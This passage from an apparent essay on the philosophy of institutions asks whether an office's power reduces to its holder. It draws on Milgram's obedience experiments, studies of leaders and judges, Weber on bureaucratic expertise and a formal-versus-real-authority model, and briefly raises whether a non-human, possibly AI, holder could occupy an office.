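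Ludwig explains how one woman's signature can be the town's refusal by comparing it to a power of attorney. If someone with that power signs a contract for an absent homeowner, the homeowner has sold her house, because people have agreed to give the proxy's signature the same legal role as her own. Not everything an employee does has this effect. When a company's lawyers file for bankruptcy, the company has filed, but when its janitor takes out the rubbish, nobody says that the company took out the rubbish. In law, attribution rules achieve the same result by determining whose act a decision counts as. Ludwig regards the company's separate legal identity as a technical device, not as evidence that the company is a further agent. It protects shareholders' own money from the company's creditors and the company's assets from impatient shareholders.

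Miller found it plausible to explain what institutions do through the joint actions of their members, but his own theory gives more weight to purposes. *The Moral Foundations of Social Institutions* (2010) treats institutions as structures of roles that serve a collective end. His standard example of how roles fit together is an army in battle. A mortar squad destroys the enemy's guns, pilots provide cover and infantry take the ground, and each group's joint action is part of a larger one. In the licensing department, the officer reads plans, the clerk keeps the register and an inspector visits the premises, so that customers can escape a burning café. On this account, an officer who never looked at the exits would be failing in her role, even if everyone in town accepted her.

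Gab, in a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Dortmund, agrees that roles best explain how institutions act, but complains that theories based on roles don't adequately explain the relation between a role and the individual in it. The complaint seems fair. If the officer thinks the two-exit rule is absurd and applies it anyway, acceptance by others explains why she is the one who decides, but not how far her refusal expresses her own will rather than the role's requirements. That difference matters to the reductive argument.

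### Positions as parts, and powers of the whole

Other theorists start from the fact that people in organisations are easy to replace. In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), the American sociologist James Coleman described the modern organisation as a structure of positions that people occupy only temporarily. A friendship holds between particular people and ends when one of them leaves, but the relation between a licensing officer and her clerk holds between two posts, so the town can replace both people without redesigning it. Coleman also criticised Weber for overlooking the purposes that officials bring with them, and he wanted to explain social systems by the actions of individuals. His account therefore does not easily support the view that offices have powers of their own, though it gives a good reason not to equate an organisation with its present staff.

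The British sociologist Dave Elder-Vass argues in *The Causal Power of Social Structures* (2010) that organisations have powers of their own, because a whole can have a power that its parts would lack if they were not related in the right way. The officer's refusal keeps the café shut because a clerk registers it, an inspector checks the premises and a court can impose a fine. If the same four people were strangers, they could not close anything. Elder-Vass would therefore say that the power belongs to the organisation and that the officer exercises it on the organisation's behalf.

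A reductionist can object that relations between people are still facts about people, so a complete description of the four and their dealings with one another would leave nothing out. Elder-Vass agrees that we can explain the power by describing the parts and their relations, but he denies that this explains the power away. Chemists can explain how water puts out fires by describing hydrogen, oxygen and the bonds between them, but water still has that power, while hydrogen on its own burns. Both sides accept the same description of the town hall, so they disagree partly about what counts as a reduction.

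The economist's habit of looking for the detailed mechanism behind every result suggests another defence of the reductive view. The philosopher Jon Elster assumed that an explanation is better the closer it is to the detail of how something came about. Jackson and Pettit (1992), in *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism*, reject this assumption and propose an alternative they call program explanation. Suppose someone heats water in a sealed flask until the glass cracks. Particular molecules struck the glass where it broke, but if they had been elsewhere, others would almost certainly have cracked it at that temperature. The temperature ensured that some molecules would crack the glass, much as a computer program ensures a result while the hardware does the physical work.

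The two-exit by-law explains why any competent official would have refused the applicant. The detailed story, in which a woman measured a plan on Monday morning and signed a form, is also true, but someone who knew only that story might suppose he was refused only because of the officer he happened to get.

Jackson and Pettit's idea challenges the reductionist less than it first appears to. They accept that individuals, not the higher-level fact, produce the result. And "any competent official would have refused" is still a statement about people, although it names none.

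### How far the two sides can agree

List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, try to reconcile individualism with holism. They roughly define individualism as the view that good explanations in social science should refer only to individuals and their interactions. Holists think that states, institutions or cultures can matter in their own right. List and Spiekermann agree with individualists that political events result from what individuals think and do, but they also agree with holists that a description of those individuals can miss the property that explains the event. They argue that an explanation has to refer to the higher level when a social regularity would persist even if the individual acts behind it changed.

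List had developed a suitable idea of causation with the philosopher Peter Menzies. On their account, C makes the difference to E if two conditionals are true:

- if C were the case, E would be the case;
- if C were not the case, E would not be the case.

Suppose a licensing officer refuses an applicant a permit under a by-law that requires two exits. The by-law made the difference, because he would have got his permit under a one-exit rule. The officer's identity made no difference, because another competent officer would also have refused him.

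Our conclusion depends on what we imagine in place of C. Suppose she had stayed in her post and signed a permit as a favour. The applicant could then have opened, at least until someone challenged the permit, so her decision made a difference even though her identity did not. Officials normally have the power to misapply a rule as well as to apply it, and an account that mentions only the rule leaves this out.

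The compromise works because the dispute over what exists is separate from the dispute over explanation. Few holists believe that social structures exist independently of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* uses "holism" both for the claim that social science cannot do without explanations in terms of social wholes and for the stronger claim that such explanations do not always need an account of the individuals underneath. Someone can accept that a licensing department consists entirely of people and still think either claim is true. Zahle and Kincaid's *Why be a methodological individualist?* puts the burden of proof on individualists. It examines arguments for their view of explanation from causation, depth, agency and normativity, and concludes that none of them establishes it.

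### The replacement test

These ideas suggest that we can test where a power comes from by changing one element of the situation, such as who holds the office, keeping the rest fixed, and seeing whether the outcome changes. For the licensing officer, the results are roughly as follows.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another competent official takes over | The post and the two-exit by-law | Another refusal |
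| Another competent official takes over | The post and a by-law that requires only "adequate" exits | Possibly a permit |
| She retires, but signs a permit anyway | The woman, her opinions and the by-law | No legal effect |
| The council amends the by-law to require one exit | The woman and her post | A permit |
| Everyone in town starts to ignore licensing | The woman, her post and the by-law | A valid refusal, but the café opens |

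In every row of the table, the officeholder's legal power stays with the post. But her social power depends on whether other people cooperate, and where the by-law leaves discretion, a different holder could decide differently.

Someone who is replaceable can still be responsible for what they do. Ludwig argues that when ten men together beat another man to death, each is fully responsible for the death, even if there was one more attacker than the killing required. Similarly, an officer who refuses a permit is responsible for the refusal, even if ten colleagues would have done the same. The test helps to explain an outcome, but it does not determine whom to praise or blame.

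Weber described an "imaginary experiment" in which one thinks away part of a chain of motives and works out what would probably have happened. He called this procedure dangerous and uncertain, and preferred to compare real cases that were alike in every respect but one. My table is such an imaginary experiment, and I wrote only "possibly" in its second row because nobody can work out by thought alone what a successor would consider adequate. Since Weber, researchers have followed real organisations through changes of officeholder to measure how much the individual matters.

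### Two ways of reducing an office to people

People who say that an office is "only people" may mean that its power belongs to the current holder, or that its power depends on everyone who recognises the rules, including the councillors, the clerk, the police, the judges and the applicants. Writers on both sides often confuse these claims, and the reductive argument above contains the same confusion. Its third step refers to "some person or persons", but its conclusion refers only to the holder.

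Money is a useful comparison. A ten-dollar bill buys the same lunch whoever holds it, so its purchasing power is not a personal quality of the holder. It buys lunch because the café owner expects others to accept it from him in turn, not because the paper has a power of its own.

The licensing officer's legal power is similar. It can't be reduced to her own power, because she holds it only in her role and it passes intact to her successor. But it might still be reduced to the power of everyone who recognises the rules. The last row of the table supports this second reduction for social power, since no café closes if everybody ignores a refusal.

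Legal power can outlast people's interest in a particular rule. A by-law from 1950 may still be valid when nobody in the town has heard of it. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained that judges and other officials share a practice of treating rules as law if they come from certain sources, such as a council acting within its powers. The old by-law counts as law as long as that practice continues. The recognition that legal power depends on may therefore come mainly from officials and concern the system as a whole.

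A defender of the non-reductive view can point out that the people who recognise the rules are also replaceable. Over sixty years, new people will replace every clerk, judge and café owner in the town, and the officer's power may hardly change, so no list of particular people captures what has lasted. This is a good reason to talk about offices when explaining events over a long period. But a reductionist can answer that at each moment some people or other recognised the rules, and that without them there would have been no power to explain. I think the two sides then disagree mainly about whether a statement about "some people or other, organised in this way" is a statement about individuals.

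### Does it matter what people recognise?

If the power of an office comes from everyone who recognises the rules, the nature of the holder may not matter, even though this reduction began as a way of saying that only people have power. Shells, paper and entries in a bank's computer have all served as money. In Ludwig's chess example, anything can serve as a pawn so long as the players can identify it again and move it. He also observes that most institutional roles are "sticky". Someone who took a job insincerely, or has since lost all interest in it, still has the role because other people continue to treat her as having it. If their acceptance is enough to keep an indifferent officer in her post, it might be enough for a holder with no attitudes at all. This argument gives the idea of bureaucratic office as a precedent for AI systems the philosophical support it needs.

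One reply is that people can make their recognition conditional on what the holder is like. The Donatists did so when they rejected the sacraments of clergy who had handed over the scriptures. British law barred women from many public offices until Parliament largely removed the bar in 1919, and before then a woman could not have acquired those offices by doing the work well. Similarly, citizens who now accept refusals from any properly appointed officer may do so only on the condition that the officer is human, even if they have never had occasion to say so. Such a condition can be removed, as the British one largely was, so it would not prove that a non-human holder was impossible.

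The comparison with chess also has a weakness. Players move a pawn, but an official has to read the plans and decide whether one wide door is adequate. Ludwig therefore defines status roles as roles that agents perform by exercising their own agency. He adds that the holder of a role such as judge or clerk is normally meant to be one of the people who accept the arrangement. A bottle cap could meet neither requirement. The condition is still agency, though, which need not coincide with being human. Even Weber, who confined meaningful action to human beings, allowed that many animals "understand" commands in ways that are not purely mechanical, though he doubted that anyone could reliably find out what was in their minds.

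Past cases can also establish only so much under the replacement test, because they have all involved replacing one person with another. List and Spiekermann's condition is that a regularity survives changes in the individuals behind it, and bureaucratic offices have often met it. But a new licensing officer who differs from the old one in temper and experience probably still fears dismissal, can explain herself to an angry applicant, and knows without being told what a crowd does in a fire. If people's acceptance of her decisions depends on any of these things, replacing one human officer with another would not have revealed it, because all of them had it.

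## How much depends on who holds the office?

Researchers have tested the influence of offices and their holders in two ways. Psychologists have kept a command the same and changed the position of the person giving it, to see whether people still comply. Economists and legal scholars have compared different holders of the same post to see whether the results differ.

### An ordinary man gives the orders

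In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), the psychologist Stanley Milgram described experiments in which volunteers came to Yale University for what they thought was a study of memory. Each volunteer, as "teacher", read out word pairs to a "learner" in the next room and had to give him an electric shock for every mistake, starting at 15 volts and rising in steps of 15 to 450. The learner was an actor and received no shocks, but he demanded to be let out at 150 volts and screamed at 285. Whenever the teacher hesitated, an experimenter in a grey coat told him to go on. In the standard version, 25 of 40 teachers went to 450 volts.

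Milgram wanted to know whether the teachers were responding to the order or to the position of the man who gave it. In another version, the experimenter got a telephone call and left the room before saying how strong the shocks should be. A second actor, posing as another volunteer, then suggested raising the shock by one step after each mistake. He kept insisting, but only 4 of 20 teachers followed him to the end. When the other 16 refused, he offered to give the shocks himself. Almost all of them protested, and five physically intervened. One large man lifted the actor out of his chair and threw him into a corner. Teachers who defied the experimenter, by contrast, remained polite.

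The drop from 25 in 40 to 4 in 20 exaggerates the effect of position, because the experimenter had also left the room. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of Milgram's versions, with 740 participants, and its figures allow some fairer comparisons.

| Who set the level of shock | Went to 450 volts |
| --- | --- |
| The experimenter, in the room | 25 of 40 |
| The experimenter, who left recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
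| The experimenter, who left a telephone number | 9 of 40 |
| An ordinary man whom the experimenter had put in charge before leaving | 11 of 20 |
| An ordinary man with no such authority, after the experimenter had left | 4 of 20 |
| The teacher himself | 1 of 40 |

An absent scientist won little more obedience than the ordinary man. But when the experimenter explicitly gave an ordinary man the authority to choose the shocks, 11 of 20 teachers obeyed him. Haslam and colleagues take this as evidence against the usual view that people do not obey their peers. They suspect that the unauthorised man failed mainly because nobody had clearly told the teachers to raise the shocks. They conclude that earlier writers may have overestimated the importance of legitimacy.

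The same result fits the idea of office rather well. The man in charge had no scientific standing, but someone who seemed entitled to appoint him had done so, much as a town authorizes a clerk to sign permits. The evidence is weak, however, because with only 20 teachers in each version, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 11 against 4 about one time in twenty.

Milgram also let a coin toss decide which of two experimenters, dressed alike and apparently equal in rank, would stay in charge. The loser took the place of a volunteer who had cancelled and was strapped into the learner's chair. When he demanded to be let out, his colleague told the teacher to continue, and 13 of 20 teachers went to 450 volts, about the same proportion as with an ordinary learner. But when an ordinary man told the teacher to shock an experimenter, every teacher stopped at the experimenter's first protest.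 Milgram compared the man in the chair to a king who can command from his throne but not from a dungeon.

In a less famous version of his obedience experiment, Milgram kept the procedure the same but used different actors as the experimenter and the learner. The number of participants who obeyed fully fell from 26 of 40 to 20 of 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This gives some support to the idea that the experimenter's position mattered more than who filled it, although Milgram compared only two pairs of actors.

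There are other reasons for caution. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often departed from his script, and many participants seem to have doubted that the shocks were real. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), a critique of several classic experiments, accepts that Milgram's results show the influence of situations but argues that psychologists drew too general a conclusion about human nature from them. The experimenter also held no office in Weber's full sense. He had no defined jurisdiction and no means of compulsion, only a coat, a laboratory and the apparent backing of Yale. Yale's backing may also have mattered less than people think. When Milgram moved the study to a dingy office in industrial Bridgeport, 19 of 40 participants still obeyed, and Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of the setting after accounting for other differences.

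### A uniform and a voice on the telephone

Outside the laboratory, people often have to recognise an official by signs such as a uniform. In Bickman's *The Social Power of a Uniform* (1974), experimenters dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard stopped people in the street and asked them to pick up a paper bag, give a stranger a dime or move away from a bus stop. More people complied with the guard than with the milkman or the civilian. Later accounts give different figures. Coglode's *We have a strong tendency to comply with those in charge*, which gives the sample as 153 pedestrians, reports that 89% gave the dime when the guard asked and 33% when the civilian did. Put This On's *The Roots And Perception Of Police Uniforms* (2020) gives compliance with the requests as 38% for the guard and 19% for the civilian. In both accounts, people complied with the guard at least twice as often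 as with the civilian.

Bickman then tested whether people complied because the guard was watching. In a second experiment (with 48 pedestrians, according to Save My Exams' *Situational Factors Research (OCR GCSE Psychology)*), the guard's success did not depend on whether he watched them. Bickman concluded that the guard's power most likely came from legitimacy. But college students who answered his questionnaires did not rate the guard as more powerful or more legitimate than the milkman, so either people are poor judges of what makes them comply or legitimacy is the wrong explanation.

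The man in the uniform was not a guard, and even a real guard normally has no right to make a passer-by pay for a stranger's parking. The pedestrians obeyed him anyway, so the uniform gave him social power without legal power.

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling tested whether nurses would obey a doctor they had never met. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a caller who gave his name as Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, the drug was not on the ward's approved list, and hospital rules barred nurses from giving medicine on a telephoned order. But 21 of the 22 set out to give it before a hidden observer stopped them. The drug was a placebo. Of 33 other nurses and student nurses who only read about the situation, 31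 said they would refuse.

Hofling did not have anyone without the title "doctor" make the same call, so his experiment does not show that the title alone made the nurses comply. About half of the nurses who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe, which is a belief about expertise as much as about position. They also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when nurses refused. The nurses who complied were therefore following the hospital's unwritten rules, although its written rules required them to refuse.

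In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment with 18 nurses, but they used a familiar drug, Valium, gave the name of a real doctor the nurses knew, and let the nurses consult colleagues. Only 2 prepared the overdose. All three conditions changed at once, so nobody can tell which mattered. In a larger 2020 study, Delaloye and colleagues put 48 hospital teams through a simulated emergency in which an actor playing a senior doctor gave an incorrect drug order. Half the teams followed it. Teams were more likely to follow it when the actor behaved more hierarchically, so the person's manner seemed to matter even though the position stayed the same.

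### Obeying a position or serving a cause

Haslam and Reicher (2012) argue in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* that people follow someone whose cause they share, rather than simply submitting to whoever occupies a position. Part of their evidence comes from Milgram's laboratory, where participants tended to continue when the experimenter told them that the experiment required it, but typically refused when he told them that they had no other choice. If they had been obeying his position, the most direct order should have worked best.

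Haslam and Reicher also ran a mock prison for BBC television, in which they randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners. In the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, Philip Zimbardo had briefed the guards on how to make prisoners feel powerless, and he concluded that brutality was a natural result of wearing the guard's uniform. Haslam and Reicher gave their guards no such briefing. The men did not automatically adopt their assigned roles, and the prisoners, who came to identify with one another, successfully challenged the guards. Assigning men to be guards did not make anyone accept their authority.

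This is a useful correction, but the evidence from Milgram's laboratory is indirect because he never measured whether teachers identified with science. Researchers later asked other people to read descriptions of different versions of the experiment and estimate how strongly a teacher would identify with the experimenter. *Shock Treatment* reports that these estimates rose and fell with actual obedience, but acknowledges the limits of judgments made long after the event. *Engaged followership and toxic science* describes online studies in which people's willingness to follow harmful instructions depended partly on how they saw the cause. Participants could leave by closing a web page, however, which is much easier than defying a scientist in person.

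Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) raise several objections in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*. They note that the readers expected teachers in one of Milgram's main versions to identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet most of those teachers obeyed. They also cite a recent experiment in which people obeyed just as much when they thought the study was a commercial marketing test. They suggest another reason the final prompt failed. The experimenter had promised volunteers that they could leave at any time, so telling them they had no choice broke the agreement. If that is right, the teachers behaved rather like Weber's citizens, who obey an official only within the rules.

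Grzyb and Dolinski ran a shortened experiment of their own, with 80 participants and a limit of 150 volts. Half the participants taught the learner the material before testing him, and half only tested him. In the group that only tested, 36 of 40 went to 150 volts, compared with 31 of 40 in the group that also taught. The difference was too small to rule out chance, but the experimenter had to prompt the teaching group significantly more often. This small change in role seems to have made people more reluctant, even though the experimenter's position was the same.

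The two explanations partly overlap. People may obey a position partly because they think it serves something worthwhile, and Weber himself expected officials to be loyal to the purpose of their office. A nurse who trusts doctors because medicine heals people is both obeying a position and serving a cause. The disagreement matters most when an office holder acts against the purpose of the office, because people who follow the cause should desert that holder sooner than people who follow the position.

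### What a new manager inherits

Obedience in an experiment lasts an hour or so, whereas an official has to work with the same people for years. The American sociologist Alvin Gouldner followed a change of manager at a gypsum plant in *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954). Talking About Organizations' *Patterns of Bureaucracy* recounts that the plant had long been under a lenient manager, whom Gouldner called "Old Doug". He gave the workers a good deal of freedom and forgave many breaches of the rules, and in return they cooperated. Gouldner called this the "indulgency pattern".

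Senior management replaced Doug with "Vincent Peele" to raise production. Peele had the same post and the same power to make rules and punish workers, but he lacked the workers' goodwill and the friendships through which Doug had got things done. He brought in new rules and more formal discipline, and the plant became much tenser. The workers compared him with an idealised memory of Doug. Gouldner called this reaction the "Rebecca myth", after Daphne du Maurier's novel about a second wife overshadowed by the first.

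Peele's case fits the example of the licensing officer, whose legal power stays with the post while her standing with colleagues mostly leaves with her. It also suggests that an office holder may use more formal authority because he lacks the informal kind. But one plant is not enough to determine how much of the change was due to Peele. He was strict and insecure by temperament, but he was also under orders to produce more, which might have made any successor tighten the rules. Researchers need to study many posts and many holders to separate these influences.

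### Separating the office from the person

The usual method starts from a simple equation:

outcome = effect of the office + effect of the person + chance

The effect of the office includes everything that stays in place when the holder leaves, such as the rules, the budget, the kind of cases that come in and the staff who prepare them. This effect is hard to separate from the holder's because each office normally has one holder at a time. Suppose that Anna, the licensing officer in Eastport, grants 70% of applications, while Ben, in Westhill, grants 40%. The two figures alone are not enough to tell whether Anna is more generous or Eastport has better cafés or a looser by-law.

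Now suppose that they exchange posts for a year.

| | Anna | Ben | Difference between the officials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eastport | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Westhill | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Difference between the offices | 20 points | 20 points | |

In either town, Anna grants 10 points more than Ben. Whichever of them is in charge, Eastport grants 20 points more than Westhill. Of the original 30-point gap, 20 points therefore came from the office and 10 from the person.

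Chance can still make equally generous officials look different. If each official in Eastport had decided only 100 applications, chance alone would produce a gap of 10 points or more about one time in seven. With 1,000 applications each, a gap that large would almost never appear. Even in large studies, random variation exaggerates the differences between officials unless researchers correct for it.

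The method also assumes that nothing else changed when Anna and Ben moved. If Westhill sent for Anna because its café trade was collapsing, her results there would reflect the collapse as well as her judgment. The equation also assumes that an official adds the same amount wherever she works, but how much the person matters can depend on the office. Suppose Westhill's by-law requires two fire exits, so both officials grant 40% there, while Eastport's requires only "adequate" exits and they grant 70% and 60% as before. The officials then differ by 10 points in Eastport and not at all in Westhill, but the equation would give the average, 5 points, for both towns.

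### Leaders who die in office

It is hard to measure how much a national leader affects the economy, because voters and rebels tend to remove leaders when the economy is already doing badly. A recovery under the next leader may therefore have little to do with him. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem by studying leaders who had died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They compared economic growth in the years before and after 57 such deaths since the Second World War for which they had suitable data.

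They tested whether growth shifted more after these deaths, in either direction, than it normally does from one period to the next, and found that it did. A simple average could have hidden these shifts, because some successors would be better than the dead leader and others worse, and the changes might cancel out. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is a very large effect for one person.

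The effect was strongest among autocrats, especially those who ruled without political parties or a legislature. Jones and Olken found no clear effect on growth among democratic leaders. This fits the idea that constraints make the holder matter less, but a prime minister's actions affect growth only indirectly. A democratic leader might have little influence on growth and still decide whether the country goes to war. The study is also about heads of government, whom Weber excluded from his pure type of official.

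### Who does the buying

In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (2023), Michael Best, Jonas Hjort and David Szakonyi studied officials much closer to Weber's type. They used records of about 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies, such as schools and hospitals. These bodies often buy through more than one procurement official, and an official often buys for more than one body, so the data contain many exchanges like Anna and Ben's. The economists used the text of the contracts to sort purchases into narrow categories, so that they would not compare cheap pens with expensive ones.

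One study attributed 39% of the variation in the prices paid for similar goods to the officials and organisations that managed the buying, with both contributing substantially. The officials who paid less also did better on measures of quality, so they did not seem to be buying worse goods.

Russian procurement law lays down detailed procedures, but an official who follows every step can still describe the goods badly or set terms that discourage suppliers from bidding. Rules that control the procedure may therefore leave plenty of room for skill. The effect of the organisation differs somewhat from the effect of an office, because it includes a hospital's location and management as well as the rules that define the buyer's post.

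The same study found that a rule's effect can depend on the official who carries it out. When Russia gave domestic suppliers an advantage in bidding, the policy improved results substantially, but only where less effective officials carried it out. Anna and Ben in the example would therefore differ more under one rule than under another, so no single figure could measure what either of them adds.

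### Judges down the corridor

Researchers can also make the comparison with American immigration judges, because several hold the same office in the same building, apply the same law and receive cases largely at random. Over several years, no judge should get much stronger cases than her colleagues, so large differences in their results probably come from the judges themselves.

In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag examined about 140,000 decisions by immigration judges. They compared applicants of the same nationality to make the cases more alike. In Miami, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another. Nationwide, female judges granted asylum in about 54% of cases and male judges in about 37%.

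The differences have persisted. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, a research group that obtains court records from the government, reported in 2017 that asylum denial rates in San Francisco ranged from about 9% with one judge to 97% with another. Its later figures show that judges granted asylum in about 38% of the cases they decided in August 2024, but in only about 19% a year later, under a new administration. Ordinary differences between colleagues cannot explain this fall. It probably reflects changes to the office itself, through new policies and pressure from above, but the government had also dismissed some judges, so changes in who held the office may explain part of it.

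An applicant for asylum must show a well-founded fear of persecution, and often the main evidence is his own story, so the judge has to decide whether to believe him. Applicants can appeal, but the appeals board generally accepts a judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. Appeals therefore correct legal mistakes better than they even out differences in whom judges believe.

### Rules, review and discretion

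Together, these studies suggest that the holder matters most where the rules leave the main question open and nobody looks closely at the answer. Examples are an autocrat without a legislature and a judge deciding whether a frightened man is telling the truth. A rule requiring two exits leaves a licensing officer much less discretion, provided that she applies it honestly and someone can check the plan. Review probably helps much more when the reviewer considers the question afresh than when he only confirms that the official followed the procedure.

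This pattern comes from comparing different studies, not from an experiment. Growth rates, prices and asylum decisions have no common scale, so we can't say whether Russian buyers matter more than Miami judges. Only Jones and Olken directly compared officeholders under strong and weak constraints, and the autocracies and democracies they compared differ in many other ways. Discretion also has benefits that a measure of consistency misses, since two judges who refused every applicant would agree perfectly, whatever the merits of each case.

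Because these comparisons only replace one person with another, they cannot reveal the effect of anything all the holders share. In the Eastport example, the table would be the same if both officials added 20 points more than the calculation assumed and both offices added 20 points less. Any leniency common to all human officials would therefore appear in the data as a feature of the office, even though a nonhuman holder might not have it.

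The obedience experiments do not fill the gap either. Hofling's nurses obeyed a voice they could not identify, but this is weak evidence that people hardly care who is behind a title, because every nurse presumably thought the voice belonged to a human doctor, who had promised to arrive in ten minutes and sign the form.

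## Who decides when the officeholder relies on staff and experts?

In many offices the signature comes last, as it would have on Hofling's ward, and a superior signs what her subordinates have worked out. Suppose the town replaces its two-exit by-law with one that requires only "adequate" exits, and hires a fire engineer to read the plans. The licensing officer still signs every permit, so she has formal authority, the recognised right to decide. If she signs whatever the engineer recommends, he has real authority, effective control over the decision.

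### An amateur facing experts

Weber thought most rulers were in the licensing officer's position. In the chapter reprinted in *Theoretical Genealogies*, he compared the political master of a bureaucracy to a "dilettante facing the expert", whether that master was a parliament, an elected president, a hereditary monarch or the people voting in a referendum.

Officials learn from their training, their daily work and the files, and they also know the office's own rules, which Weber counted as a technical skill in itself. They protect this advantage through secrecy. Weber accepted that diplomats, armies and competing firms need some secrets, but he thought officials kept far more than their work required. He called the "office secret" an invention of bureaucracy, and observed that officials fight a parliament's attempts to gather information for itself. Even an absolute monarch could lose to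 his officials. According to Weber, Frederick the Great's decrees against serfdom came to nothing because Prussian officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

Yet Weber also described bureaucracy as an instrument that works for anybody who gains control of it. A single official can neither start it nor stop it, and he is loyal to the office's purpose. An occupying army therefore has to replace only the top officials, and the rest will carry on. Weber argued that burning the files would not prevent this, because officials and citizens would keep following the same rules out of habit.

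It is hard to see how officials can both outmatch their master and serve any new master who takes over. Weber warned that being indispensable does not prove that officials have the upper hand. Slave economies depended on slaves, he pointed out, yet the slaves had no power. He left open how much influence officials' own opinions had in any given country. The two claims are easier to reconcile if we separate aims from means. A conqueror can order a new tax and get it, but officials decide how much each person pays, and he has to ask the officials who collect the tax whether it is wise.

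### Prussian town halls under the Nazi regime

Heldring (2025), in *The Cost of State-Building*, tested whether a capable bureaucracy would serve a ruler with radically new aims. Prussia gave its towns wide powers to run their own affairs from 1808, when Bavarian towns could not hire staff without approval. After Prussia unified Germany in 1871, towns on both sides of its old border belonged to one country, and from 1933 they lived under the same dictatorship.

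The Gestapo, the secret police, was in charge of deporting German Jews. Historians disagree about how much local government helped, but in Leipzig it helped a great deal. In January 1942 the mayor called together the heads of the police, finance and labour offices to prepare for a transport. The city provided a school gymnasium as an assembly point, and its officials checked the list of names, adding people they thought were missing and striking out those they believed were dead.

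Heldring compared 525 municipalities within 50 kilometres of the old border, allowing for the number of Jewish residents in 1939, local support for the Nazi party and the presence of the Gestapo. Between 1941 and 1945, the formerly Prussian municipalities deported about 45% more people than the others (37% if read directly from the logarithmic scale). For an otherwise average municipality, the estimate implies 126 deportations on the Prussian side and 88 on the other.

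Before 1933, party thugs attacked Jews without the help of local government, and the 744 recorded incidents were no more common on the Prussian side. This suggests that stronger antisemitism there does not explain the gap. Heldring also compared different stops of the same deportation train, so that the train's size, route and crew could not account for the result. About 74% more people were deported from Prussian stops than from the others, and the figure falls close to the border estimate when he leaves out Berlin.

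The same municipalities collected more tax per head and provided better public services, both before and after 1933. Their officials had no experience of deporting people, but they knew how to keep addresses up to date and move people across a city. These skills served the new policy as well as they had the old ones. This strongly supports Weber's view that a bureaucracy's abilities are available to whoever directs it.

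This evidence gives weaker support to Heldring's view that officials will serve anybody. Municipalities on both sides of the border took part in the deportations, and the 37% figure only compares more capable municipalities with less capable ones. A law of April 1933 had also let the Nazis dismiss Jewish officials and political opponents throughout the civil service, not just at the top. The Nazis made each step of the persecution legal before ordering it, so Heldring cannot tell whether officials would have carried out illegal orders. This matters for a theory in which people obey commands because valid rules authorise them.

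The effect was concentrated in places where the Nazi vote had been high, where the regional party leader had started deporting people on his own initiative, and where more of the staff were tenured civil servants. Individuals could still resist. Friedrich Lehmann, who ran Frankfurt's finance department and was part of the Nazi local government, had Jews taken off transports and in 1944 hid a Jewish woman in his house.

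The Prussian police had obeyed an earlier government much less readily. Bondeli (2025) studied the years after the revolution of 1918, when the new republic inherited police chiefs who had served under the monarchy. Some of them used their authority to help violent opponents of democracy. The government replaced these chiefs at different times in different places. After they were replaced, anti-democratic groups mobilised less and won fewer votes, and the risk of political violence fell. The republic had the legal right to command the police from the start, but it had little real control until it chose its own chiefs. This is compatible with Weber's claim, which concerns someone who knows how to gain control of the apparatus, but winning an election or a revolution may not be enough to gain that control.

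### A model of formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, turned Weber's observation about experts into a mathematical model. In the model, a superior with formal authority can always reverse her subordinate's decision, but she does not do so if he knows much more than she does and their aims are similar enough.

Suppose the licensing officer can let a café open under any of several sets of safety conditions. At first these all look alike to her and to the engineer, and at least one is so bad that neither would choose blindly. Both then study the plans. The officer finds out exactly what each set of conditions would lead to with probability E, and the engineer does with probability e. Otherwise, they learn nothing. If the officer is informed, she imposes the conditions she likes best. If only the engineer is informed, he proposes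 his favourite and she accepts it, because it is better for her than keeping the café shut. If neither is informed, the café stays shut.

Their expected payoffs are:

superior's payoff = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g_P(E)

subordinate's payoff = E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − g_A(e)

B is what the superior gains when her favourite option goes ahead, and b is what the subordinate gains when his does. She expects a share α of B when his favourite goes ahead, and he expects a share β of b when hers does. Both shares are above 0 and at most 1, and a share of 1 means that one person's favourite suits the other perfectly. The middle term of both equations includes (1 − E)·e, the probability that she is uninformed while he is informed. The last terms, g_P(E) and g_A(e), are the time and effort that she and he must spend to become informed with probabilities E and e.

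If the officer has 400 applications on her desk, she may study so few of them properly that E is only 0.1. The engineer does little besides study applications, so let e be 0.9.

| Who is informed | Probability | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% | The officer's choice |
| Only the officer | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | The officer's choice |
| Only the engineer | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | The engineer's proposal |
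| Neither | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | The café stays shut |

The officer's own choice prevails in 10% of cases and the engineer's proposal in 81%. Under the replacement test, a new officer with different preferences but equally little time would change at most a tenth of the outcomes, while a new engineer could change four fifths.

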